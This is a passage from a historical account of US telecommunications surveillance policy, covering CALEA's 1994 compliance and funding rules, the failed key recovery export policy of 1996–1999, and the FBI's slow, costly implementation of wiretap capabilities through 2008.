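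The law similarly required a carrier to decrypt only what it had encrypted itself and could still decrypt. The House Judiciary Committee added that carriers were free to sell an encryption service for which they kept no means of decryption. A carrier could therefore avoid the duty to decrypt by leaving the keys with its customers. The FBI accepted this while the administration was still promoting Clipper as its answer to encrypted calls.

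Carriers could not meet the requirements without new software from the companies that made their switches, so the act also required those companies to supply the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. The House Judiciary Committee expected carriers and manufacturers to agree on prices through ordinary contracts, and did not want the FCC to regulate these charges.

Congress let the telephone industry make the first attempt at turning the law's four general requirements into detailed specifications. A carrier or manufacturer that followed a published industry standard counted as compliant, a rule known as a safe harbour. The Attorney General had to consult the industry's standards bodies but could not overrule them. Anyone who thought a standard deficient, including the FBI or a privacy group, could ask the FCC to write a better one. A carrier could also comply without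 following the standard, and it had to comply even if no standard existed.

The FBI came to dislike this arrangement. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reports the FBI's complaint that the act let the industry decide what law enforcement needed. The FBI would have preferred to ask for a feature and make the companies explain why they could not provide it. But the carriers valued the safe harbour because it gave them control over the first version of the standard. They were accepting a permanent duty, and this control gave them some protection against an expensive interpretation of that duty.

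The maximum fine was still $10,000 a day, as in the 1992 draft, but it had become much harder to impose. The fine could begin only after a court had found that a company had failed to comply and had issued an order that met the two tests. The judge also had to consider the company's good faith, its ability to pay and the effect on its business. Manufacturers faced the same maximum. A year of fines at that rate came to about $3.7 million, which might well have been less than a large telephone company would spend modifying its switches, so the threat of a court order was probably more important than the fine.

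### Who would pay

The act set separate rules for equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. The government could pay all reasonable costs of modifying it. If a carrier asked for the money and did not get it, the law treated the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. The carriers therefore had very little to lose if Congress provided too little money, but the FBI would have to wait for them to replace or upgrade their old switches.

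Congress authorised $500 million for these payments over four fiscal years. The Office of Technology Assessment called the figure a compromise among widely different estimates, few of which rested on formal engineering analysis. Companies told GAO that upgrading a switch would cost between $15,000 and about $100,000. At those prices, upgrading the roughly 20,000 landline switches would cost between $300 million and $2 billion, before counting cellular systems. The authorised sum came to $25,000 per switch, which was enough only if most upgrades were fairly cheap. The authorisation also didn't provide the money itself, so carriers had to wait for Congress to appropriate it.

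Carriers normally had to pay for compliance in equipment they installed after 1 January 1995. Including a function in a new design usually costs much less than adding it to a switch already in service, which made this less of a burden. If a carrier thought the cost excessive, it could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable. The FCC had to consider the effect on public safety, residential telephone rates, competition, privacy and the carrier's finances. If the FCC agreed, the Attorney General could either pay the extra cost or accept that the equipment counted as compliant without the wiretap functions.

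These terms were better for the carriers than the committee's version of a few weeks earlier, which had no FCC ruling of this kind and left more to the courts. The final version also let carriers ask the FCC for permission to recover their costs through interstate rates. But it authorised only a fixed total of $500 million, whereas the committee's bill had also authorised whatever further sums proved necessary after 1997.

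The government also had to pay for capacity, the number of taps a carrier could run at the same time. The Attorney General had a year to tell carriers how many simultaneous taps they would need to handle in each area. A carrier counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for any expansion. Much of the cost therefore depended on the FBI's estimates, which gave carriers a reason to resist high ones.

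The FBI nevertheless got what it had wanted most, a requirement that telephone companies consider wiretaps when buying new switches. Since 1970 the companies had been obliged only to help with taps on the networks they already had. They opposed the new duty in 1992 but accepted it in 1994 in exchange for public money, a large part in setting the standards, and an assurance that their competitors would have the same duty.

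### The industry in 1994

CALEA applied to an industry of many companies, a few of them very large. After the break-up of AT&T, seven regional Bell companies provided most local telephone service. Hundreds of independent companies provided the rest, and the telephone association's smallest members had fewer than 100 subscribers. Long-distance companies, cellular companies and new local competitors were also common carriers. A cable or electricity company would become one if it sold telephone service to the public.

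The law was easier to carry out across so many carriers because only a few companies supplied their switches. Three of the four main switch makers were foreign or had foreign parents, but they could not avoid the requirements because their American customers needed switches they could legally use. The House Judiciary Committee expected to rely mainly on this commercial pressure, with carriers specifying the wiretap functions when they ordered equipment. It expected the government to need to fine a manufacturer only when the contracts failed.

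But market concentration had not been enough to get carriers to install the wiretap functions voluntarily. The same four manufacturers were selling switches in 1992, and the Bell companies were already talking to the FBI. Until the act placed the same duty on all carriers, manufacturers had little reason to develop software that no carrier would buy.

Regulation gave carriers cost-recovery options that AT&T lacked when it sold Clipper telephones. The FCC controlled rates for interstate calls, and the states largely controlled rates for calls within their borders. A regulated company could ask to include the cost of wiretap software in its rates, as it did with other expenses, although the act did not guarantee that the FCC or the states would agree. Carriers also faced limited competition, because as of September 1994, legislation and court orders restricted or prohibited some kinds of telecommunications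 competition (GAO 1994).

Customers had even fewer ways to avoid the law. They could not buy local telephone service from a foreign company, and every American carrier would have the same duty. They were also unlikely to notice the difference. The top of the range for landline switches, $2 billion, came to less than $15 for each of the country's 138 million lines, and much of that would come from taxpayers or be spread over several years of telephone bills. Law enforcement officials predicted an insignificant effect on the average bill. The Office of Technology Assessment was not sure they were right, but the cost was unlikely to make many people give up their telephones.

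A customer could still keep the police from understanding a call by attaching an encryption device to the line, including one bought from a foreign manufacturer. Carriers had no duty to prevent this.

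## Key recovery and the industry alliance, 1995 to 1999

After Clipper sold poorly, the administration still wanted police to be able to decrypt private communications, but it gave up on a government chip with government-held keys. Jarvis and Martin recount that on 12 July 1996 the White House proposed that "trusted private sector parties" should hold the keys instead of federal agencies. Users would also be able to recover lost keys. Officials now preferred to call the idea key recovery, and manufacturers could build it into ordinary software.

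Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, later described the change as largely marketing. In his account, people were going to lose their keys and would want somebody to keep a spare, so the only remaining question was who would keep it.

Key recovery dropped Clipper's secret cipher, special hardware and government custodians. If those had been the main obstacles, it should have sold much better.

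### The bargain of 1996

Key recovery remained voluntary inside the United States. The government again used export controls to encourage it, but this time companies could have part of the reward before building anything. Vice President Gore announced the offer on 1 October 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put it into force on 30 December. The same rule moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department and became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002.

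Under the rule, a company could export a recoverable product with keys of any length after a single review. It could also export products without key recovery, up to the 56-bit strength of DES, if it submitted a satisfactory plan for making or selling recoverable ones. The previous limit for easy export was 40 bits. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so an eavesdropper who could try every 40-bit key in a minute would need about 45 days to try every 56-bit key. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could receive neither kind of product.

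The 56-bit offer ran from 1 January 1997 to 31 December 1998. The plan was a letter from senior management setting out benchmarks and milestones, and the bureau promised to decide on it within 15 days. Every six months the company had to report its progress and ask for renewal. It could also cite taking part in a government pilot programme or sitting on an advisory committee as evidence of commitment. A distributor only had to describe its intention to offer recoverable products.

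A company that lost interest at the end of the two years could still service the 56-bit products it had already exported. It could also apply for licences to sell more of them to existing customers, provided the quantities were not out of proportion to what those customers already had.

The rule set much stricter requirements for the recoverable products themselves. The software was not supposed to encrypt anything until government officials with legal authority could recover the key "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Its output had to identify a key recovery agent (the person or firm responsible for the spare keys) and give the agent enough information to find the right key. A product could do this by attaching to each message a copy of its key that only the agent could decrypt, much like Clipper's access field.

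A key-recovery product could exchange messages with ordinary encryption software as long as officials could decrypt the traffic in at least one direction. Its customers, unlike Clipper's, would therefore not have needed the other party to have a matching device.

Agents had to hand over a key within two hours of a lawful request and keep the request confidential. Their staff needed either a recent security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check. A company could act as its own agent if the people who held the keys were independent of the rest of the organisation. Since suitable agents might take time to appear, the bureau could approve a product before its maker had named an agent, but the maker had to name one by 31 December 1998.

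### The Key Recovery Alliance

The day after Gore's announcement, eleven organisations said they were forming an alliance to develop strong, exportable encryption. Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) lists Apple, Atalla, Digital Equipment, Groupe Bull, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR, RSA, Sun, Trusted Information Systems and UPS. UPS was the only one whose main business was not computing or security.

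The founders described key recovery as a way to retrieve lost or damaged keys without storing them with a third party. They said it could also meet the needs of police with a court order. IBM's representative expected a great deal of new business once companies were confident they controlled the recovery of their own keys. Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA, was less enthusiastic. He said export controls were "a fact of life" and the alliance would at least let customers use whatever governments allowed.

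By December 1996 the alliance had 40 members, according to *KRA_gak* (1996), a mailing-list copy of its press release. The newcomers included America Online, Motorola, Novell and Mitsubishi. The alliance listed five objectives, none of which mentioned the police. The first was to speed up the worldwide use of strong encryption, and another was to make products with and without key recovery work together. The alliance set up working committees, and IBM announced a software framework that would let developers use different key recovery systems in an application without rewriting it for each one.

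Jarvis and Martin report that the alliance eventually had more than fifty members, and a spokeswoman for Gore spoke of a critical mass of companies willing to work with the government. In October 1997 the alliance registered as a joint research venture, which limited the damages its members would owe if they lost an antitrust case. The notice in the Federal Register (1998) names only 14 companies. The alliance later withdrew four of these names, saying they had been listed by mistake. One of the four was Sun, which the original announcement had listed as a founder.

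The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1998) records 27 additions to the register in April and July 1998, including Boeing, Fujitsu, Toshiba and Hewlett-Packard. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) records four more in December, when Apple left. With the corrections, the register had 40 members at the end of 1998. RSA and UPS, both founders, appear in none of these filings under their own names. The register may have left out companies that supported the alliance without formally joining the venture, but the absence of two founders suggests that membership did not always mean much.

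The alliance registered three purposes with the Department of Justice (1998): to find commercially acceptable ways to recover encrypted information, to make different systems compatible, and to promote their use. These were reasonable joint projects for computer companies, but none obliged a member to sell anything. The alliance was still accepting members in December 1998, and it is unclear when it disbanded.

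Bidzos told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help and others had not wanted to refuse a government proposal outright. He had mixed feelings himself. In September 1997, less than a year after helping to found the alliance, he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

### Plans, products and customers

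Officials regularly cited the number of plans as evidence that the policy was working. By late 1997, 40 companies had submitted plans and the government had approved 32, according to *Encryption*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's report on export controls. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in a speech on 10 February 1998 that 47 had been approved (reproduced in Young 1998, *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey*). *The Office of Strategic Trade and Foreign Policy Controls*, also from the bureau, gives the final count as 64 plans submitted and 61 approved by the end of 1998. The bureau had not rejected any.

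These numbers are good evidence that companies wanted to export 56-bit encryption, since approval of a plan gave them that right at once, but poor evidence that anybody wanted key recovery. Suppose a software company expected 56-bit exports to add $5 million to its profits over two years, and expected to spend $500,000 on writing a plan and employing a small team to meet its milestones. By submitting a plan, the company would come out $4.5 million ahead even if it never sold a recoverable product.

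The six-monthly reviews limited this somewhat, because a company that did no work risked losing its export right. But the reviews measured progress against milestones that the company had proposed and the bureau had accepted, and a company could meet those milestones even if nobody bought the product it developed.

Finished products are better evidence than plans, and there were fewer of them. The bureau had approved four for export by late 1997 and 20 by the end of 1998, about one for every three approved plans. Some companies may have had more than one product, so the share of companies that finished one could have been lower. A company also had reasons to finish a product that few customers wanted, since it could then export it with keys of any length and show the bureau that it was keeping its promise.

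The bureau's reports on key recovery give the number of approvals but no sales figures. Reinsch said that the encryption licences approved in 1997 were worth $4.7 billion, but they covered all kinds of encryption and up to ten years of shipments, so the figure does not show how much demand there was for key recovery. The most direct evidence comes from companies, some of which told the bureau when it asked for comments on its rule in early 1997 that no market existed for key recovery features. They had an interest in saying so, but officials eager to show that the policy was working would surely have publicised any large sales.

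A little is known about who would have held the keys. By late 1997 the bureau had approved four American organisations to act as their own key recovery agents. This was the natural arrangement for a company worried about losing its files, and it did not require an outside firm to hold the keys.

### Stored files and live conversations

Businesses had a use for some kinds of key recovery. If an engineer encrypts the only copy of a design and then dies, resigns or forgets the password, the employer may lose years of work. The employer would probably pay for a spare decryption key to prevent this, whatever the police wanted.

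A business gains almost nothing, however, from a spare key to its telephone calls or to messages in transit. Two computers choose a key when they connect and can discard it when they finish. If something goes wrong partway through, they can choose a new key and send the message again. Both parties already have the contents, and either can keep a copy. A spare key also adds a risk, because anyone who has recorded the traffic and later steals the key can read all of it.

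The police, though, were worried mainly about conversations. An officer with a wiretap had the encrypted signal but neither of the computers that could decrypt it, and could not ask the suspect for help without revealing the tap. For a stored file, investigators could often get a warrant for the computer or order the company to produce the contents. Recoverable files would still have helped them when the owner refused to give up the password or the company itself was under suspicion, but would not have let them decrypt wiretapped conversations.

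This disagreement was hard to see because both sides used the phrase "key recovery." The alliance meant a service that customers controlled, while the government's rule required secret access, within two hours, to communications as well as stored data. A company could therefore support key recovery as the alliance defined it without intending to sell what the government required. McConnell's argument about lost keys had the same weakness, since it was a good reason to back up the keys to files but didn't justify keeping the keys to calls.

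The government's treatment of banks suggests that it understood part of this. In May 1997 it announced it would allow exports of home banking software with keys of any length and no key recovery. The bureau explained that banks were subject to explicit legal requirements and had consistently provided transaction records in response to lawful requests. Investigators could get the information from the bank, so they did not need key recovery. Banks were also some of the keenest customers for strong encryption, and they now had no need to buy the recoverable kind.

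### What a spare key would cost

In a 1996 study, the National Research Council had already advised the government to bring its encryption policy closer to market demand. In the passages that Jarvis and Martin quote, the council concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks and that the government should loosen export controls gradually but not eliminate them. It said the government should respect the needs of police and intelligence agencies, but only "to the extent consistent with good information protection".

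A more technical attack came in May 1997 with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, a paper coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded campaign group. It argued that key recovery on the scale the government wanted would make users substantially less secure and cost them much more. It also argued that building the necessary systems securely would be enormously complex and beyond the field's competence at the time. The contributors included inventors of modern public-key cryptography, so officials could not easily dismiss them as amateurs. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the center, told Jarvis and Martin that the report stopped the government from saying it knew what it was doing and people should trust it.

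To meet the two-hour rule, an agent that kept two vetted employees on duty day and night, so that no one person could release a key, would need 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff. Staff on call at home would be cheaper. A large agent could spread the cost over thousands of customers, but its database would be a much more attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. A small company that held its own keys would avoid that danger but find it much harder to meet the government's requirements.

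Officials mostly replied that they had not chosen any one design. In February 1998, Reinsch told exporters that the government did not focus narrowly on a single technology and expected the market to make those judgments. This answered the complaint that Washington was imposing a bad product, as it had tried to do with Clipper. It did not address the security argument, which applied to any system that gave outsiders fast, secret access to very large numbers of keys.

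The bureau also argued that its policy was good for business because it treated recoverable products more generously than others, so American companies could capture a larger share of what it said was a growing world demand for them. This would have been a substantial benefit, but the demand did not exist.

### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

In March 1998 the administration began intensive talks with the computer industry. On 16 September Gore announced a new policy, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) brought it into force on 31 December, the day the two-year offer ran out. Companies could now export most 56-bit products after a technical review, without submitting a plan or progress reports. In this part of the market, companies that had spent two years working on key recovery had no advantage over the rest.

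The new rule also allowed exports with keys of any length, with or without key recovery, to several groups of customers. These included foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in about 45 approved countries. Exporters of recoverable products no longer had to name an agent. The deadline for naming one had been that same day, so a company could have exported a "recoverable" product throughout the two years without telling the government who would hold the keys.

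The administration did not give up key recovery completely. The rule still let recoverable products go to more customers than other products could, and it also favoured products that let a company's system administrator recover the contents of messages. Companies were willing to make these because many employers wanted that control over their own networks. The administration also planned a technical centre to help the police keep up with new communications technology, a much more modest aim than making encryption around the world readable on demand.

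A year later the administration lifted most of its remaining export restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* summarises the changes announced in September 1999, which allowed encryption of any key length to be exported, after a technical review, to most customers outside a few prohibited countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) added these changes to the regulations that January.

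### Why the policy ended

Most of the eleven people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought the computer industry had done more than anyone else to end the policy. McConnell called it the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Reinsch didn't believe there was a single cause, but said everybody understood that key recovery would not work if the companies did not want it to. Their accounts are more useful than the lobbyists' because both men had worked for the administration that lost. But they were speaking more than twenty years later, and 44 of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin approached did not take part.

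Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He thought the main causes were court rulings and public anger about privacy. The best-known case was Daniel Bernstein's, who wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and she later ruled against the Commerce Department's version of the controls. But the government obtained a stay while it appealed, and a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar case brought by the programmer Phil Karn. McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned the litigation. The courts might have ended the controls eventually, but they had not forced the administration to act by September 1998.

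Congress had not forced it either. Members introduced bills to free encryption exports and bills to promote key recovery, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate in 1997 or 1998, according to *Encryption*, the corresponding chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's next annual report. The deadlock left the existing export rules in place, which suited the administration if it wanted to keep them, but it also left the FBI with no prospect of a law requiring key recovery at home. The companies' support in Congress probably mattered most as a warning that the administration might lose control of the policy if it waited too long.

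Public knowledge of cryptography had a larger effect than the small number of PGP users suggests, because it allowed foreign companies to make competing products. The bureau cited a 1997 survey that found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the United States. It replied that American encryption was generally better and that the country's dominance of the software market was not seriously threatened. But it conceded that few if any customers checked the encryption's quality before buying. They went by price, features and advertised strength, and some foreign companies used the American export controls in their marketing. If so, better engineering would not have protected an American company that had to advertise a shorter key.

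Foreign opposition to key recovery made the companies' case much stronger. The 1996 rule allowed key recovery agents outside the United States if the bureau accepted them, so a German customer could in principle have left its keys with an agent in Germany. But the system could work widely only if other governments wanted it. In September 1997 Robert Litt told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Justice Department that much of the world was moving towards a consensus for key recovery (Litt 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*), but there was little sign of one. France supported the American position, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted guidelines earlier that year that permitted key recovery without endorsing it. In October the European Commission explicitly rejected the idea.

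Industry opposition is therefore the best short explanation for the failure of key recovery, but it succeeded partly because of conditions the companies had not created. Customers had little need to recover encrypted conversations, other governments would not require key recovery, and American law let companies sell encryption without it at home. The government's only real leverage was export restrictions, and the longer it kept them, the more business it risked giving to foreign companies.

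This was also a problem for intelligence agencies. Reinsch recalled that if foreigners were going to buy strong encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about. He said the FBI director never understood this.

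## Making carriers comply, 1995 to 2008

The companies that promised key recovery could drop it when customers showed no interest, but telephone carriers had a legal duty to comply with CALEA by 25 October 1998. In March 1998 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that no carrier had modified any equipment and that the FBI had paid out nothing. The Inspector General audited CALEA for Congress about every two years until 2008, and these audits are the best record of how the law worked in practice.

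### The standard and the punch list

CALEA let the industry write the detailed specifications first, but the FBI set out what it wanted in June 1996. A year later, the cellular carriers' association complained to the FCC that talks over the specifications had deadlocked because law enforcement was demanding more than CALEA or the wiretap laws allowed. In December 1997 the Telecommunications Industry Association published a technical standard, J-STD-025, and any carrier that followed it could claim the safe harbour.

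The FBI wanted eleven further capabilities. The Justice Department admitted that CALEA did not require one of them and offered to compromise on another. The remaining nine became known as the punch list. One would let police keep listening to a conference call while the suspect was on hold, and another would give them any digits the suspect dialled after a call connected. Some would only confirm that the tap was working. The telephone company Qwest, which was asking for more time, later put the punch list at 5 per cent of the capabilities police required, but manufacturers expected to earn $414 million from it, on top of $916 million from the core standard.

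In March 1998 the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add all nine. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had coordinated the experts' attack on key recovery, thought the standard already went too far. It objected to giving police the location of the antenna a mobile phone was using, and to the rules for packet data, which networks send in small, addressed pieces. Under those rules, police who had permission only for the addresses might also receive the contents.

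Manufacturers wanted the FCC to settle the dispute and then allow at least 24 months to build the equipment. The request was reasonable, since a carrier later told auditors that wiretap software usually took 18 to 24 months to develop. In January 1998 only one manufacturer expected to meet the October deadline. In September the FCC postponed it to 30 June 2000 because carriers could not buy equipment that met even the industry's own standard.

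The FCC left the uncontested parts of the standard unchanged and considered only the 11 disputed capabilities, according to the Federal Register (1999). In August 1999 it kept the two capabilities that the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed and added six of the nine on the punch list.

### The appeal

Telephone companies and privacy groups together challenged the FCC's order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the Clipper years, worked on a brief supporting the challenge for Sprint's wireless business and other companies. In August 2000, in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court struck down four of the six punch-list items but upheld the location and packet requirements.

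The main legal question was what counted as the "call-identifying information" that carriers had to supply. CALEA defined it as dialling or signalling information that identified the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. Under the industry standard, these words meant telephone numbers. The FCC also included the tone that announces a waiting call, which it called an origin, and putting someone on hold, which it said could be a "temporary origin". The judges found that the FCC had never explained this reading, though they did not rule it out. They considered the lack of explanation especially serious because Congress had let the industry write the first standard, and the FCC had identified nothing wrong with the industry's definitions.

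The FCC had also neglected the act's instructions to choose cost-effective methods and keep the expense to residential customers low. It had received estimates as high as $4 billion for the core standard alone, but it relied on the manufacturers' revenue forecasts, which left out some of the carriers' costs. Even on those figures, the punch list added 45 per cent to the cost, which the FCC considered "not so exorbitant" as to rule anything out. When a judge asked whether 90 per cent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied only that he supposed it was "a line-drawing exercise".

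The demand for digits dialled during a call raised a privacy problem too. Someone using a calling card dials a second telephone number after the call connects, but someone telephoning a bank may dial an account number. The FCC recognised the problem but still required carriers to be able to supply all these digits under a pen register order. To get that order, police had only to certify that the information was relevant to an investigation, whereas a wiretap required probable cause.

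The decision only delayed the mandate. In April 2002 the FCC restored all four capabilities and gave carriers until 30 June to provide them. It defined an origin or termination as a party or a place, which could include a switch, and treated a telephone number as one way of identifying it. The FCC defended the cost of the punch list by noting that the FBI was already buying software for carriers, and that five manufacturers had put all six capabilities into a single upgrade, so removing some of them might save nothing.

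The argument over the standard had lasted almost six years, longer than Congress had given carriers to comply. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General wrote in 2004 that carriers had stalled CALEA by challenging standards or failing to develop adequate ones. That seems a little harsh, since the appeals court had agreed with much of their challenge. The FBI could also have accepted the core standard first and fought for the extras later, as one carrier's representatives suggested to the auditors.

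### Extensions without penalties

In January 2000 the FBI offered carriers a way to install the wiretap software during their normal upgrades. The FBI would support a carrier's request to the FCC for more time if the carrier supplied a timetable and information about recent wiretaps on its network, and did not delay installation on the switches police used most. About 1,400 carriers, with 10,784 switches, requested extensions to June 2002. In 2002, 607 carriers with 7,317 switches asked for two more years, and in 2004 about 400 carriers with 1,287 switches did the same.

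The FBI saw this decline as progress, assuming that about 1,000 carriers had stopped asking because they now complied. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General doubted this, partly because some of the 400 carriers in the last round might not have been among the original 1,400. Nobody had a complete list of carriers, because the states licensed them and did not always keep their records up to date.

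The FBI later complained that repeated extensions were harming investigations, although it had supported most of them. In April 2003 it told Verizon, BellSouth and SBC that it would not support their latest extension requests because they had refused to meet urgent police needs. Withholding support gave the FBI little leverage, since the FCC automatically granted a provisional extension of up to two years to any carrier that filed a proper request.

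By 2006 the FBI had brought no enforcement cases under CALEA, so the carriers that complied had done so without a court ever imposing a fine. The FBI explained that the act excused old equipment until the government agreed to pay, and that extensions protected newer equipment. An industry representative argued that the Justice Department had never found a case in which it could prove both a violation and the loss of important evidence. Local police said, as the FBI had in 1992, that they did not seek orders for taps they knew the carrier could not perform. One official said a court hearing would have taken three months when the tap was needed at once.

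### Buying software for everyone

Carriers and the FBI also disagreed about which equipment was old enough for the government to pay for. Carriers wanted to include any switch whose model was on the market by the act's cut-off date of 1 January 1995, even if they had installed it later. In early 1998 the Justice Department offered to share the cost of deploying the software on switches installed up to that October. The carriers refused because they wanted all of those switches to count as compliant unless the government paid. They sued, and lost in August 2000.

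Meanwhile, the FBI had found a way around much of the problem by buying right-to-use licences, which let carriers use a manufacturer's CALEA software without paying for it. If it had reimbursed every carrier separately, hundreds of companies would have bought the same software from a few manufacturers and billed the government. The act allowed the FBI to reimburse only carriers, so each agreement also included at least one carrier. In September 1999 the FBI agreed to reimburse Ameritech for a licence from the Canadian company Nortel. Once Nortel had received the full fee, every American carrier with the relevant Nortel equipment could have the software free.

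Under agreements in place by the end of 2001, Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, was to receive $170 million, Nortel $102 million, Motorola $55 million, Siemens $40 million and AG Communications $30 million, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. These five manufacturers accounted for more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment lines. The FBI later spent another $50 million on software that could send tapped calls to the police over ordinary telephone lines.

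In practice, carriers could also use the free software on switches they had installed after 1995, so for software they got some of what they had failed to win in court. FBI officials had foreseen that the industry might portray the Nortel deal as moving the cut-off date, but they wanted carriers to have working software quickly.

With so few manufacturers, the FBI could organise the purchases easily, but it had no competing offers for the software, which weakened its bargaining position. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Nortel first asked for $207 million and came down in stages to $101.8 million, but would not provide adequate data on its costs. The government estimated the development cost at $47.2 million, then reduced the estimate to $36 million. Adding the 20 per cent profit that the FBI allowed brings the lower estimate to about $43 million, less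 than half the final price.

The FBI tried to justify the price in other ways. It compared the offer with what Nortel expected to charge individual carriers, but Nortel had not yet sold the software to anyone. It also judged that $25,000 was reasonable for a landline system and $45,000 for a cellular one, and multiplied these prices by the number of Nortel systems to get $101.7 million, suspiciously close to the price it had just negotiated. The FBI left this calculation out of its formal justification. The head of its finance division saw an "apparent large gross profit" in the offer and refused to call the charge reasonable.

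The FBI's director approved the deal anyway. Some members of Congress wanted to spend the CALEA money on other things, and officials thought Nortel's proposal was the only practical way to commit it at that point. They also hoped that a finished product would persuade carriers to start serious talks and show Congress some progress. The high price was understandable for these reasons, but Nortel presumably knew that the FBI needed a deal.

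Manufacturers originally asked for $734 million for all the licences and settled for about $447 million. The discount does not show that the final price was fair, because the opening demand may have been too high. In each audit from 2000 to 2006, the Inspector General said it lacked the information to judge whether the prices were reasonable.

### From software to working wiretaps

A carrier with a software licence still had to load and activate the wiretap software in its switches, train its staff to set up taps, adopt security procedures and sometimes buy more hardware. By November 2003 the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million, but it had an agreement with only one carrier, Qwest, to deploy the software at locations where police did most of their wiretapping. That $6.2 million deal was to prepare Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Olympics, and $4 million of it came from counter-terrorism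 funds.

The FBI's figures in the 2004 audit show software loaded on 6,127 of 14,677 landline switches, or 42 per cent, and on 85 per cent of cellular switches. The FBI could only estimate how much of this software carriers had activated. Its estimates were 10 to 20 per cent for landline switches, 50 per cent for older cellular switches and 90 per cent for newer ones. The audit describes these percentages in some places as shares of the loaded software and in others as shares of all switches. The number of landline switches with activated software would be about 600 to 1,200 on the first reading and about 1,500 to 2,900 on the second.

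Even the second reading may be too low. Five landline companies told the auditors in 2006 that 2,909 of their 5,420 switches complied, almost as many as the FBI's highest figure for the whole country. The companies had an interest in appearing compliant, and the auditors did not check the companies' numbers. The FBI's estimate was also weak, because CALEA did not require carriers to report which switches complied. The auditors concluded that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew the true rate.

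The carriers' answers are more useful for comparing old and new equipment. All five landline companies said that every switch they had installed after 1995 complied. Three cellular companies, which had only post-1995 switches, said the same. Among the older landline switches, 39 per cent complied. One company had activated none of its 1,900 older switches, another had activated one of 290, and a third had activated all 634. Several companies said they were waiting for the FBI to pay, a sensible choice that the law allowed.

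If these answers are roughly right, carriers installed the wiretap functions where the law required them to pay for them. One cellular company put its cost at about $40 million, almost none of which it could recover from the FBI. Free software surely helped, but it was often not enough on older landline switches.

In September 2005 the FBI finally reached agreements with two landline carriers, for $2.9 million covering 1,158 switches and $1.6 million covering 667, or about $2,500 a switch. Another carrier had asked for $170 million, more than three times what remained in the fund, and the FBI broke off talks. Other landline companies reported spending about $24,000 and $33,000 a switch, although networks differed too much for a close comparison.

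The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI spent $4.6 million from the fund in 2006 and 2007, nearly all of it on those two agreements. Congress took back about $40 million in 2007, leaving $5,037. In all, the FBI had spent roughly $459 million from the fund, 98 per cent of it on software licences. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported in January that manufacturers had met their obligation to provide CALEA software and that carriers were implementing it.

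### What it cost

The estimates in the audits often covered different parts of the job, which makes them difficult to compare.

| Date | Source of estimate | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Before the act passed | Telephone industry | $3–5 billion | Compliance |
| Before the act passed | FBI director | $500 million–$1 billion | Compliance |
| 1999 | Five manufacturers | $1.33 billion | Expected revenue from the core standard and punch list |
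| By March 2000 | FBI | $749 million | Implementation, including places with few wiretaps |
| December 2003 | FBI | $204 million more | Priority switches and some additional features |

Both sides had reasons to skew their cost estimates. The FBI wanted Congress to think the law was affordable, and the industry expected the government to pay much of the bill. The FBI's early estimate looks closer to what the government eventually spent. By 2006 the FBI had also spent about $93 million on administration and more than $40 million on temporary wiretap methods for switches without the software. With the $459 million, that brings the federal cost to about $590 million.

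That total leaves out the carriers' own spending, which nobody added up, so the industry's estimate could have been closer to the true cost for the whole economy. The government could afford the programme partly because it left much of the work undone, and activating every old switch would have cost more. In 2002 the FBI thought that another $100 million would equip about 1,500 of its 6,000 priority locations, or roughly $67,000 each.

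### What the police got

Police found the software very useful where carriers had activated it. Previously, officers and telephone company staff had to be at the switch, and the results could take weeks to arrive. Carriers could now set up taps anywhere on their networks from a central office, often within a day. They could also run more taps at once, which addressed the most common complaint in the FBI's 1994 survey.

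But carriers charged police about $2,200 for a tap with CALEA features, compared with about $250 for a traditional tap, according to the officials and companies the auditors interviewed. Some carriers would deliver landline taps only over special high-capacity lines, which cost about $1,300 per switch to install. A California agency with about 225 switches in its area would have needed roughly $292,500 for installation alone, so it used traditional taps instead. Of 82 agencies that told the auditors they conducted electronic surveillance, 31 said carriers' charges limited how much they did.

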